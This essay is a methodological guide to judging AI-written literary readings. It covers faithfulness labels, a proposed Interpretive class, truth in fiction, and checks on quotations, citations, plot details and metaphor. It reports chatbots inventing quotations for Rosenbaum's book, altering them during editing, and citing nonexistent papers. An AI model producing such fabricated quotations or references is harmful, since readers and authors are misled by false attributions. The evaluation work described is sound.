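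Putting context back into a claim can change what gets checked. Wanner and colleagues show how "He was a director" can become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", so that the checker ends up testing the date. They suggest showing the checker both versions and asking only about the short one. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) instead stores a core statement with separate qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" has the qualifiers "2026" and "excluding overseas departments", so if the year is wrong, only that qualifier is marked wrong. Someone working by hand can get most of the benefit from a table with one row per claim, giving the claim, the full sentence it came from and the passage that bears on it. The passage should be specific to the claim, because *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that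 splitting claims helped only when each small claim had its own evidence, and that repeating the same evidence for all of them could make the results worse.

### The VeriGray labels

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact set of labels for the next step. It introduces VeriGray, a collection of labelled summaries for testing programs that detect unfaithful content. In the paper's definitions, *D* is the source document, together with knowledge of the language, including how people use it to imply things. *E* is knowledge about the world, and *s* is the sentence being tested. ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬*s* means "not *s*", and *D* ∪ *E* means the document and the world knowledge together.

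| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-Fact | *s* states no fact | "would you like to learn more?" |
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and every event, relation and state in *s* has an equivalent in *D* | Article and summary both report the opening of a jet's "black box" in Moscow |
| Implicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *s* is not explicitly supported | The article mentions two championships awarded without bidding; the summary adds that the later one was "not the first" |
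| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | The summary gives one boxer's or fighter's eighth title defence to his opponent |
| Out-Dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s* | A green jacket becomes a Masters victory |
| Fabricated | *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s* and *D* ∪ *E* ⊭ *s* | The summary says a golfer tied a record with his two holes-in-one, but the record was for all players that day |
| Ambiguous | *s* or *D* has several meanings, which lead to different labels | In "relocated … due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", the year may date the protests or the move |

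The annotator follows a decision tree to label each sentence. They ask whether the sentence states a fact, then whether the document entails or contradicts it. If the document does neither, they look for outside facts that would settle the question. If the sentence has two plausible meanings, they go through the tree once for each and label it Ambiguous if the answers differ.

Claims that depend on facts outside the text need their own label. For example, a newspaper article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary of the article includes the claim that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf followers would call this supported because they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but other readers would find nothing about six Masters victories in the article. Both judgments are reasonable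 given what each reader knows. The claim is an *outside-knowledge claim*, which the text establishes only when combined with facts about the world. Annotators who used the Out-Dependent label had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact.

Ding and colleagues labelled 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. Some of the summaries came from an earlier benchmark, and GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B wrote the rest. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI annotated the sentences and reviewed each other's work. Five language models then checked the labels for mistakes, except those marked Ambiguous or Out-Dependent, and the students made the final decisions.

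The documents supported 74% of the sentences, 61% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 15% contradicted the documents or were fabricated, but this rate varied widely between models, from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 6% for GPT-5 to 32% for Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the models, about 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. These models are now old, so their rates matter less than how they compare. GPT-5's benchmark score could depend more on whether outside-knowledge claims count as errors than on how many errors it made, since 16% of its sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous.

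*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often labels based on faithfulness penalise true additions. When the researchers deleted the elaborations from a set of answers, an automatic labeller marked 23.2% of the factually correct answers as hallucinated, down from 52.9%.

### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable"

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, tried to separate harmless additions from harmful ones. Eleven annotators marked hallucinations in 660 summaries that were difficult for automatic detectors. A hallucination was *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it and a reader would accept or welcome it. It was *questionable* if the classification "may differ depending on whom you ask", and *unwanted* if it was clear and not benign.

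These labels describe reactions to a claim as much as the support for it, and annotators had trouble agreeing on them. Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, an *agreement coefficient*, to measure how far annotators agreed beyond chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear cases, which were consistent summaries and unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 when they grouped benign cases with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they also included questionable cases.

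The labels were still more informative than a yes-or-no score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, but joint seventh when they counted all three kinds, because so many of its additions were benign.

Ding and colleagues ask what a claim follows from, instead of whether readers would welcome it. One FaithBench summary dates a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the article says only that it was the prize's 46th year. All the FaithBench annotators had called the summary consistent. Under VeriGray's definitions it is Out-Dependent, because someone has to look up which year was the 46th. This approach is a clear improvement for dates and prizes, since two people who disagree can check the answer.

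### Where an interpretation ends up

Like the intrinsic/extrinsic division, these definitions put the secrecy reading in the same class as the invented letter. Let *D* be "The Sick Rose" and *s* the secrecy reading. The poem entails neither *s* nor ¬*s*. Adding world knowledge *E* does not settle the question, because critics who know Blake's other works and the history of the period still disagree about the worm. So *D* ∪ *E* ⊭ *s*, and the reading meets every condition for Fabricated.

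The poem's several possible meanings do not justify labelling the reading Ambiguous. To say that the poem supports the claim if the worm means secrecy, but not if it means something else, assumes the reading in order to support it. The same argument would equally support the computer worm, so it cannot separate good readings from bad ones.

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) offers a better alternative by adding a label for *implied entailment*. The label covers conclusions that need an extra mental step, such as logic, world knowledge or an understanding of figurative language. For example, from "After reading the ARR reviews, Kim had to go stuff himself with cheesecake", people readily infer that Kim found the reviews unpleasant. (ARR is a peer-review system for research papers.) Models trained on four standard entailment datasets recognised at least 90%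 of explicit entailments but only 50% to 71% of implied ones, so the new label captures inferences that older tests mostly missed. However, an implied entailment must still be definitely correct given the text, so the label doesn't cover any reading of Blake's worm.

Two recent works give interpretations their own category. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which examines claims in computer science papers, includes a prompt for a *model judge*, a language model used to rate another model's output. The prompt offers "interpretation" as a label beside "supported", "overstated" and "contradicted". The label is for claims that explain a result or judge its importance, and that the results neither confirm nor refute. This is close to what literary evaluation needs, but the label requires no minimum level of support, so a remark about meaning with no evidence for it would qualify.

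*Traceable Scholarship* (2026) sets a higher standard. Under it, a claim such as "Kant divides humankind into several races in a given text" needs a reference to the passage and edition. To claim that Kant's universal history is in tension with his racial classification, a writer must connect several pieces of evidence, explain the inference and its strength, and deal with counterexamples. A finished essay should meet that standard, but the standard is too demanding for a label that an annotator has to assign before weighing the evidence.

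The missing class belongs between these two. Call a claim *s* *Interpretive*, for a given text and interpretive frame, if it meets three conditions:

1. It concerns what the text means or how its parts fit together. It does not concern which words the text contains, what the author did or what a scholar wrote.
2. *D* ∪ *E* entails neither *s* nor ¬*s*.
3. At least one real passage or fact counts as a reason for *s* under the frame.

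Condition 1 excludes the letter, because whether Blake wrote it concerns what the author did. Condition 2 excludes readings that the text or the facts refute, such as the jealous reading of Othello's "Excellent wretch!" speech. Condition 3 excludes arbitrary readings. If a model generates the claim that the worm stands for Portugal and nobody can find a reason for it, the claim is an *unsupported reading*. This fault differs from fabrication because the reader can see that the claim has no support and has not been given false evidence.

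The third condition is deliberately easy to meet. The words "secret" and "love" are enough for the secrecy reading, and the label does not mean the reading is good. What counts as a reason still depends on the frame. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes replacing yes-or-no verdicts with several kinds of support, and points out that such categories are useful only if annotators can apply them reliably. Annotators seem most likely to disagree about the third condition.

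### The six Blake claims

| Claim | VeriGray label | Label with the new class |
|---|---|---|
| The seventh line reads "And his dark secret lust" | Contradicting | Contradicting |
| In a third stanza, a gardener cuts the rose down | Contradicting, if *D* includes the poem's length; otherwise Fabricated | the same |
| A worm is destroying the rose | Implicitly-Supported | Implicitly-Supported |
| The worm stands for secrecy, which spoils love | Fabricated | Interpretive |
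| The poem is about venereal disease | Fabricated | Interpretive |
| Blake confirmed this in a letter | Fabricated | Fabricated |

Only the two readings change. The paraphrase is implicit because in the poem the worm's "love" destroys the rose's life, so a strict annotator would not find an exact equivalent for "a worm is destroying". None of the six claims is Out-Dependent, but "The poem first appeared in 1794" would be.

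Rewording a claim can change its label. "The worm is death" is Interpretive, but "Some critics read the worm as death" is Out-Dependent, because anyone can look up the critics. A model could avoid making interpretive claims by attributing every reading to someone else. Readers would then need to check the attributions, since the model might have invented the critics.

### What is true in a story

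VeriGray's definitions also assume that *D* and *E* do not contradict each other, which is reasonable for news but often false for literature. Blake's worm is invisible and flies, unlike any real worm. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every sentence, so if *E* includes the fact that worms do not fly, even the invented letter becomes Out-Dependent. An evaluator of fiction therefore needs a rule for which real-world facts to include in *E*.

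The philosopher David Lewis offered such rules in his 1978 essay "Truth in Fiction". He used the idea of a *possible world*, a complete way that things could have been. Some possible worlds contain a teller who recounts the story as known fact. Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, draw three principles from the essay:

1. A claim is true in the story if it holds in every world where someone tells the story as known fact.
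2. A claim is true in the story if it holds in those of these worlds that are most like our own.
3. A claim is true in the story if it holds in those of these worlds that are most like what the author's community believed the world to be.

The first principle allows only what the story states or entails. The second and third also add background, changing it only where the story requires. Under these two, Blake's worm flies but everything else stays as normal as possible, so his rose has roots although he mentions none.

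Pichler and Pagel use sentences about Arthur Schnitzler's short story *Amerika* to show how the principles diverge. The story's narrator arrives in America and remembers his former lover Anna. The two of them used "America" as a private name for a spot behind her ear.

| Claim about the story | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna was once the narrator's lover | true | true | true |
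| The narrator hated the smell of Anna's hair | false | false | false |
| Science could determine Anna's scent precisely | false | true | false |
| The Emperor of Austria-Hungary is Franz Joseph | false | false | true |

Pichler and Pagel based the second principle on present-day knowledge, so it allows a modern analysis of Anna's scent but no emperor. They also report the philosopher Gregory Currie's objection that this principle makes irrelevant real-world facts true in a story. It would, for example, put computer worms somewhere in the world of "The Sick Rose". The third principle avoids this problem and is usually safer for older texts.

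An evaluator can't use either of Lewis's principles to determine what the worm in Blake's poem stands for, because someone who told the poem as known fact would be reporting a real rose and a real worm. The principles fix the problem with the Out-Dependent label for fiction, but they concern what happens in the story and what its world is like, so symbolic readings still need the Interpretive label.

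### What a story leaves open

Under the first principle, as Pichler and Pagel apply it, a claim counts as false unless it is true in every relevant world. *Amerika* never explains how the lovers parted, so, oddly, both "Anna left the narrator" and "Anna did not leave the narrator" count as false.

The German literary theorist Wolfgang Iser called such places *Leerstellen*, or *gaps*. He described reading as a process in which people keep revising their expectations and supply what the text does not specify. Pichler and Pagel define a gap as a missing relation between things the text states, which prompts the reader to connect them. *Amerika* presents a happy love affair and a man who no longer knows where a letter would reach Anna, but leaves out what happened in between. The story also omits Anna's shoe size, but that is not a gap in this sense because no reader needs it to make sense of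 the rest.

This is why the Interpretive class includes claims about how a text's parts fit together. "Perhaps Anna left him" answers a question the story raises, and the narrator's loneliness is some evidence for it. "Anna left him", stated as a fact of the plot, is too strong. Models often make this mistake. Foster and colleagues describe a LALA question whose ideal answer had to admit that two interpretations remained possible, and report that models often committed to one in such cases.

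### Testing models on Lewis and Iser

Pichler and Pagel tested whether language models could apply these distinctions. They wrote German sentences about *Amerika* and Wolfgang Borchert's story *Das Brot*, and gave the models the full text of each story. In the Lewis test, the models labeled 68 to 74 sentences as true or false for each story and principle. In the Iser test, they labeled 60 sentences per story and could also choose a third label, "not fully articulated", for gaps.

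One researcher wrote the Lewis sentences and the other annotated them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.774 to 0.850 for *Amerika* and from 0.941 to 0.971 for *Das Brot*. They wrote the Iser set together, so it has no agreement score. They then kept only the sentences they fully agreed on. This gives a clear answer key but removes the debatable cases, where an evaluator most needs help.

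The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Qwen model, a Ministral model and a version of Gemini Flash, which the paper identifies as 2.0 in one place and 3 in another. The scores here are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Gemini did best throughout. Its highest scores on the first Lewis principle were 1.000 for *Amerika* and 0.986 for *Das Brot*. Its best scores were between 0.841 and 0.916 on the two principles that require background knowledge, and 0.752 and 0.783 on gaps.

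Explaining the theory in the prompt mostly did not help. A plain prompt told the model to act as a literary scholar and choose a label, while a theory prompt also stated the relevant principle in formal terms. On the Lewis tasks, the average score for *Amerika* was 0.822 with the plain prompt and 0.674 with the theory prompt, and for *Das Brot* it was 0.828 and 0.656. On the gap tasks, the plain prompt scored higher by 0.25 and 0.20.

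Those averages combine opposite effects. With the theory prompt, Gemini's score on gaps rose from 0.54 to 0.75 for *Amerika* and from 0.64 to 0.78 for *Das Brot*, while Claude's fell from about 0.4 to almost zero on both. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 0.18, so Claude's result looks more like a failure to return usable labels than a misunderstanding of Iser. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that theory confuses models in general, but it does show that evaluators should test a prompt on the particular model before relying on it.

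Identifying gaps was the hardest task, which Pichler and Pagel attribute to the abstract judgment it requires. A model can call a sentence true or false by finding one decisive passage, but to call it "not fully articulated", it has to consider the whole story and conclude that no passage decides the matter. Part of the difference may come from having three labels to choose from instead of two, but the scores do not show how much.

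Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern with different texts in VeriGray. Models acting as detectors missed most of the Ambiguous and Out-Dependent sentences, and usually mistook the Out-Dependent ones for supported, but they were much better at recognising plain paraphrase. With access to the annotators' web pages, GPT-5 labelled over 60% of the sentences Explicitly-Supported, and less than 4% of those were unfaithful. An evaluator could reasonably let a model approve the paraphrases and have people check the rest.

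## Checking quotations, citations and story details

Four of the six claims about "The Sick Rose" can be marked right or wrong: the altered line, the third stanza, the paraphrase and the letter. An evaluator should check claims like these before weighing any reading, because readings often depend on them. If a model's only evidence that the worm stands for lust is the line "And his dark secret lust", a quick look at the poem will show that the line isn't there and the argument has no support. Evaluators should also start by checking quotations from scripture and reports of court rulings.

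The checks go in this order:

1. Fix the edition, and for a translated work the translation.
2. Search it for the exact words.
3. If they are not there, search for the closest passage.
4. Decide whether the difference is a variant reading, a paraphrase in quotation marks or an invention.
5. Read the passage around the quotation.
6. If the output cites a critic, find the work and the page.
7. If the output describes the plot, find the passage that shows who did what.

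### Matching the words

It matters which edition a quotation is checked against, because many works exist in more than one wording. *Hamlet*, for example, has three early printings that differ in hundreds of places. A model that quotes Kafka's *Amerika* in English may have translated the German itself, which is acceptable if the answer labels the translation as the model's own.

A search for a quotation's exact words will fail on trivial differences unless the evaluator removes those differences first. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models support medical answers with word-for-word quotations, ignored capitalization, extra spaces and the difference between curly and straight quotation marks. For poetry, an evaluator should also ignore the slashes that mark line breaks, but should keep the capitals if the claim is about them.

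Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the fragments around it appeared in the source in the right order. They ignored fragments of fewer than ten characters, which is risky for verse. "O Rose, thou art sick … lust … Does thy life destroy" would pass even though "lust" isn't in Blake's poem, because the word has only four characters.

When the exact search fails, approximate matching can find the nearest passage. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), a paper on small models that answer from retrieved documents, includes a short program for this. The program uses a standard similarity measure that finds the longest run of characters two strings share, then looks for more shared runs on either side of it. The similarity is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters in the shared runs and *T* is the total length of both strings. The program labels a quotation "exact"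 at 0.8 or above, "partial" from 0.5 and "inaccurate" below that.

The table gives this measure for four quotations, compared without capitals or punctuation. The two versions of Blake's seventh line have 24 characters each and share the first 21, so their similarity is 42/48, or 0.88.

| Quotation in the output | Closest line in the chosen edition | Similarity | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And his dark secret love" | the same | 1.00 | correct |
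| "And his dark secret lust" | "And his dark secret love" | 0.88 | altered |
| "To be, or not to be, ay, there's the point" | "To be, or not to be, that is the question" | 0.75 | genuine variant |
| "The gardener cut her down" | "Has found out thy bed" | 0.43 | invented |

A threshold of 0.8 flags the invented line, but it also flags the genuine *Hamlet* line, which comes from the First Quarto of 1603, and passes the altered Blake line as "exact". Raising the threshold to 0.9 would flag the Blake line but still flag the *Hamlet* line, and lowering it to 0.7 would pass both. No threshold accepts the *Hamlet* line and rejects the Blake line, because the Blake line is closer to its standard text than the *Hamlet* line is.

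So the score is useful for finding the right passage, but a person should compare the two lines because the score is a poor measure of whether the quotation is genuine. If the text has other known versions, the evaluator can add them to the texts searched. With the First Quarto included, the *Hamlet* line would score 1.00.

The score also depends on the length of the passage a quotation is compared with. A perfect quotation of the seventh line of "The Sick Rose" scores only 0.25 against the whole poem, because *T* then includes the other seven lines, and the program would mark it as inaccurate. Evaluators should compare a quotation with passages of about the same length.

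### Variant, paraphrase or invention

The evaluator needs to find the wording in a named edition, draft or translation before calling a mismatch a variant, even if the author could have written it. If no such source turns up, the quotation may still be a paraphrase in quotation marks, or real words attributed to the wrong source.

All of these turned up in one book in 2026. Steven Rosenbaum, a media entrepreneur, had used ChatGPT and Claude while working on *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. A reporter for The New York Times asked several of the people quoted in it whether the words were theirs. The article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, gives their answers:

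- The journalist Kara Swisher never said the words credited to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations were not in the book they supposedly came from, and that they were wrong as well.
- Meredith Broussard's words were real, but came from a 2023 radio interview and not from her book *Artificial Unintelligence*.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first part of a quotation but not the second. He thought the second part would have been acceptable as a description of his work without the quotation marks.

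McIntyre's remark suggests a useful test: whether the sentence would still be a fair account of the passage without the quotation marks. If it would, the model has put quotation marks around a paraphrase, which is a smaller fault than invention. The fault is more serious if the argument depends on the exact wording, as literary arguments often do.

A reader who says that the worm's "dark secret love" in Blake's "The Sick Rose" is really lust is offering an interpretation, and plenty of other readers would defend it. Putting that claim in quotation marks, as if Blake had written it, misreports the poem and makes the interpretation look proved.

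An evaluator can show that a quoted line is not in an eight-line poem, but can rarely show that an author never wrote a sentence anywhere. When an AI reading quotes a letter that the evaluator cannot find, the accurate verdict is therefore often "not found", with a list of the editions and archives searched. A reading that quotes a letter needs to include a citation showing where it can be found.

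### What ordinary editing missed

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations in his book failed scrutiny, though it had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview, says about 20 fabricated quotations got past some 30 people who worked on the book. The 26 may include genuine words attributed to the wrong source.

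Rosenbaum says that editors and proofreaders challenged citations and caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source. Some errors that read cleanly survived. This is roughly what one should expect, because an editor reading a manuscript can see that a sentence is clumsy or contradicts another page, but a well-made fake quotation has neither fault. The only way to catch one is to open the source and look for the words.

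Rosenbaum also knew about the problem. According to *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, a blog post about the book, he would give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotations and get back some that were not in the transcript. AI Directory reports, at second hand, that he marked the notes that came from AI and sent them to a fact-checker.

One possible explanation is that the AI introduced errors after the quotations had been checked. Rosenbaum writes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. His account doesn't show how many went wrong this way, but it is a good reason to check quotations after the last AI edit.

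A single book can't show how often editing fails, but it isn't the only case. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica, a technology publication, retracted an article over AI-generated quotations. Harbinger's notes recommend opening every link and confirming that the exact words are on the page. This is tedious, but it would have caught Swisher's quotation, Barrett's and probably Broussard's.

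### Reading around the quotation

A quotation can match the source word for word and still be misleading. "Good fences make good neighbors" appears in Robert Frost's "Mending Wall", but the neighbour says it and the speaker of the poem doubts it. If a model quotes the line as Frost's advice, the quotation will pass an exact search, but the interpretation will be wrong. The evaluator should therefore read enough of the text before and after the quotation to learn who is speaking, to whom, and whether anyone replies.

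Some current models quote accurately when the source is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and asked for a quotation with every claim. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the source, apart from trivial differences. Smaller models did much worse, with match rates of 69.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66.2% for GPT-4.1 mini. The study didn't test quoting from memory, so for a poem these figures are mainly a reason to paste the text into the prompt.

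Claude Opus 5 attached a quotation that matched the source to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one case it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and the quotation included the recommendation for aspirin but not the week. Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the same guideline sections. When a second model searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. An evaluator who finds that a quotation supports only part of a claim should check the nearby text for the rest before calling the claim fabricated.

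### Checking that a critic said it

Models also invent scholarship about a text. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 10.2% and 98.4% of answers named a paper that does not exist, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their references were right in every detail. These were medical references, and the rates for literary criticism could differ.

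The evaluator should search for the cited title, then compare the author, year and journal. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier work in which fabricated references often joined a real author to a title that nobody had written, so finding the critic's name in a catalogue is not enough. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a fake reference looks exactly as well supported as a real one until someone checks it.

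A citation can name a real source that does not support the claim. This error is called *misgrounding*, and only someone who reads the cited page will notice it. Suppose an AI-generated reading includes the claim that Nathan Cervo interprets Blake's worm as Satan. 瀬名波's review of the criticism attributes that interpretation to Cervo, which makes the claim credible, but the proper way to check it is to read Cervo's own article.

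Another model may not be a reliable checker of citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page. In about two-thirds of the cases where a model approved a bad citation, it also claimed that the page "expressly states" the point, or used similar wording. Many of the legal passages included a direct quotation, and among the hard cases with quotations that GPT-5 wrongly approved, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. A plain text search would easily have shown that they were missing, so it should be done before asking a model to judge the citation.

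### Who did what in the story

Even careful readers make mistakes when they check claims about plot, though the task looks easy. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) contains 96 language-model summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. The models are now obsolete, but what the study showed about human checkers still applies.

Three annotators judged every sentence of every summary, ignoring commentary on themes, and found 35 unfaithful summaries. Their agreement was nearly perfect, with a kappa of 0.85. Subbiah and colleagues also tried two other methods. In one, three of the researchers read the summaries and argued until they agreed. In the other, GPT-4 flagged possible errors and new annotators accepted or rejected them.

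The final count was 60 unfaithful summaries, so the first group had missed 25 even though its members agreed with each other. No method found all 60, since two were caught only by the original annotators, four only by the researchers and six only with GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also led annotators to accept errors that did not exist, which the researchers had to remove.

The missed errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one story, a man turns down a woman who approaches him, and his husband then calls her a Karen. In the summary, the same man turns her down and calls her a Karen. In another story, the narrator throws tracking devices out of a car window. In the summary, she forces someone else to throw them. Both summaries have the right characters and objects, so a reader who remembers the scene finds nothing odd.

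An evaluator can check a plot claim by breaking it into who acted, what they did, to whom and when, and finding words in the text for each part. The evaluator should then read to the end, because a later passage can change the meaning of an earlier one. In one STORYSUMM story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and reports that "Her heart was mine". The summary describes someone hoping to find love, which fits the earlier passages but not the later one in which he cuts out her heart to eat it.

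Novels are harder to check because the relevant passage may be hundreds of pages away. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot faulty summaries of long stretches of fiction, with errors such as wrong names, reversed events and false causes. On texts of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), five commercial models given a plain prompt had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83, with DeepSeek-V4 Flash scoring highest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The test included only 100 summaries of texts that long, and newer models are now available.

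Showing a model only the excerpts that seem relevant can make it worse at checking story details. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.67 to 0.50, although GPT-5.2's stayed at about 0.75. Models also rejected faithful summaries for using different words from the novel or leaving out minor details. When a model reports a plot error, a person should ask for the passage and read it.

Checking some claims about plot requires interpretation. In one STORYSUMM story, a stray terrier is certain that his name is Tomorrow because a girl once said "I'll see you tomorrow" to him with such feeling. A summary called him "a small terrier named Tomorrow", and the researchers marked this as an error because the reader is meant to see that the dog has misunderstood. They are surely right, but searching the story for the word "Tomorrow" would not have revealed the error.

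## Judging readings of metaphor, irony and symbol

When Juliet appears at her window, Romeo says, "It is the east, and Juliet is the sun!" Taken literally, the sentence is false, because Juliet is a girl of thirteen. Romeo obviously has something else in mind, but Shakespeare never writes it down, so an evaluator has no line to compare an explanation with. Suppose that three models explain the line differently:

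- *Warmth:* Juliet brings light and warmth to Romeo's world, and his day begins with her.
- *Danger:* Juliet will burn anyone who comes too close.
- *Dawn:* The sun is rising as Romeo speaks, so the scene begins at daybreak.

The dawn reading is wrong because it takes the metaphor as a remark about the sky, when the scene is set at night and Juliet soon mentions "the mask of night" on her face. The danger reading is strained. The sun does burn, and Romeo asks this one to "kill the envious moon", but he also wishes he could touch Juliet's cheek. The warmth reading is apt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* quotes a similar reading by the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Cavell adds that the moon, which other lovers use as their emblem, is only Juliet's reflected light, and he leaves his list of meanings open by ending it with "and so on".

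Romeo's sentence entails neither the warmth reading nor the danger reading. A strictly literal checker might even rate the dawn reading higher, since a sun in the east suggests morning.

### Does a metaphor have a message to get right?

Philosophers disagree about what a paraphrase of a metaphor restates, and the answer affects how strictly to score the paraphrase. In his 1967 lectures, Paul Grice explained metaphor by starting from the assumption that speakers try to be truthful and relevant. "You're the cream in my coffee" is so plainly false if taken literally that the listener looks for another message, perhaps that the listener is a luxury the speaker can no longer do without.

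Searle's *Metaphor* also holds that the words keep their ordinary meaning while the speaker means something else by them. A speaker who says "Sally is a block of ice" means that Sally is extremely unemotional and unresponsive. Searle admits that such paraphrases lose something, but thinks that the speaker's claim is true exactly when the paraphrase is.

An evaluator can test a paraphrase of a metaphor by looking for a situation in which the speaker would stand by the metaphor but reject the paraphrase. If Juliet turned out to be harmless, Romeo would not take back "Juliet is the sun", so he does not mean that she is dangerous. If she brought him no joy, he probably would take it back.

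The test depends on whose meaning is in question. Romeo doesn't know that this love will kill him within days, but Shakespeare does. A critic could therefore bring back the danger reading as a different claim, about what Shakespeare is hinting, which needs support from the rest of the play.

A common objection to Grice is that his account seems to require one definite message, whereas people can plausibly paraphrase the same metaphor in different ways. Searle allows that Romeo might mean a range of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, which suggests that speakers imply some things strongly and others only weakly. The weaker the implication, the more responsibility the listener takes for it. This distinction is useful for scoring. An explanation of Romeo's line should include his delight in Juliet, but it may leave out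 the reflected moonlight without losing marks.

*Metaphor* (Black, 1955) argues that a metaphor creates meaning through the interaction of its two subjects. In "Man is a wolf", readers apply common beliefs about wolves to people, which brings out some human features and hides others. On this view, a literal paraphrase always loses some of the insight. An evaluator who accepts this can credit a paraphrase of "Juliet is the sun" for the features of Juliet it brings out, but shouldn't treat it as a full replacement for the line.

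The common beliefs behind a metaphor need not be true. Searle takes "Richard is a gorilla" to mean that Richard is fierce, nasty and prone to violence, and this paraphrase can be right even though real gorillas are mostly gentle. But the beliefs should belong to the period when the text was written. A model might take "Juliet is the sun" to mean that Romeo's life revolves around her, but when Shakespeare wrote the play in the 1590s, most people still thought that the sun went around the earth.

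Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, rejects the idea that metaphors have a second meaning. For Davidson, "Juliet is the sun" means only that Juliet is the sun, and it is false. It makes people notice things about Juliet, much as a joke can make someone appreciate a fact without stating it. Davidson argues that "Juliet is like the sun" prompts similar thoughts, yet critics don't usually claim that a simile has a hidden meaning. Davidson also challenges the view that a metaphor carries a message plain prose can't express, because expressing messages is what plain prose is for.

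Davidson still thinks paraphrase can help a reader see what a more skilled reader sees. Davidson explains Cavell's "and so on" by saying that there is no end to what a metaphor can make people notice. If Davidson is right, an evaluator can't write a complete answer key and should instead ask whether the paraphrase helps someone see Juliet as Romeo does. On this view, the danger reading is unhelpful rather than false, but the dawn reading is still false because it gets the time of day wrong.

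Davidson seems right that the list of things a metaphor suggests has no natural end, but wrong that there is nothing to get right. If Mercutio replied that Juliet was cold and dull, he would be disagreeing with what Romeo meant by calling her the sun. Hills (2008) likewise argues in *Problems of Paraphrase* that many metaphors can be paraphrased in the spirit in which they were offered.

An evaluator can use different philosophers' accounts for different figures. Searle's works well for "Sally is a block of ice", which most people would paraphrase in nearly the same way. Romeo's line is more open-ended, and Black and Davidson give good reasons not to demand a paraphrase of it.

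### Checking that the words are figurative

Some apparent metaphors are literal. Davidson repeats an example from the critic William Empson, in which John Donne writes that our blood labours to beget "spirits". Modern readers take the word as a metaphor, but Donne believed that spirits were a thin, active part of the blood. Words can also be literal and figurative at once. Romeo's dying words, "O true apothecary! Thy drugs are quick", refer both to the man who sold him the poison and to death.

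Models and trained people disagree about many borderline cases. In *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models*, Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025) had ten models mark every metaphor in 94 film reviews that two of the researchers had already coded by hand. GPT-4.1 mini did best, with a median F1 score of 0.79 after further training on four-fifths of the reviews. Two of the researchers then sorted its disagreements with the human coding in 19 reviews under nine reasons, counting some phrases under more than one.

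| Reason for the disagreement | Example | Only the people marked it | Only the model marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal and figurative senses are hard to separate | "join the list" | 34 | 56 |
| The metaphor is very conventional | "the very near future" | 59 | 12 |
| The metaphor could be a word or the whole phrase | "a member of that undistinguished club" | 22 | 26 |
| Personification | "the fury mother nature can unleash" | 30 | 7 |
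| Grammar signals the metaphor | "glassy eyes" | 21 | 7 |
| The phrase is true both ways | "a dark, enclosed horror film" | 8 | 6 |
| The original likeness is hard to see | "red herring" | 0 | 12 |
| The comparison is explicit | "as funny as a root canal" | 10 | 0 |
| Only part of a word is metaphorical | "eye-catching" | 5 | 4 |

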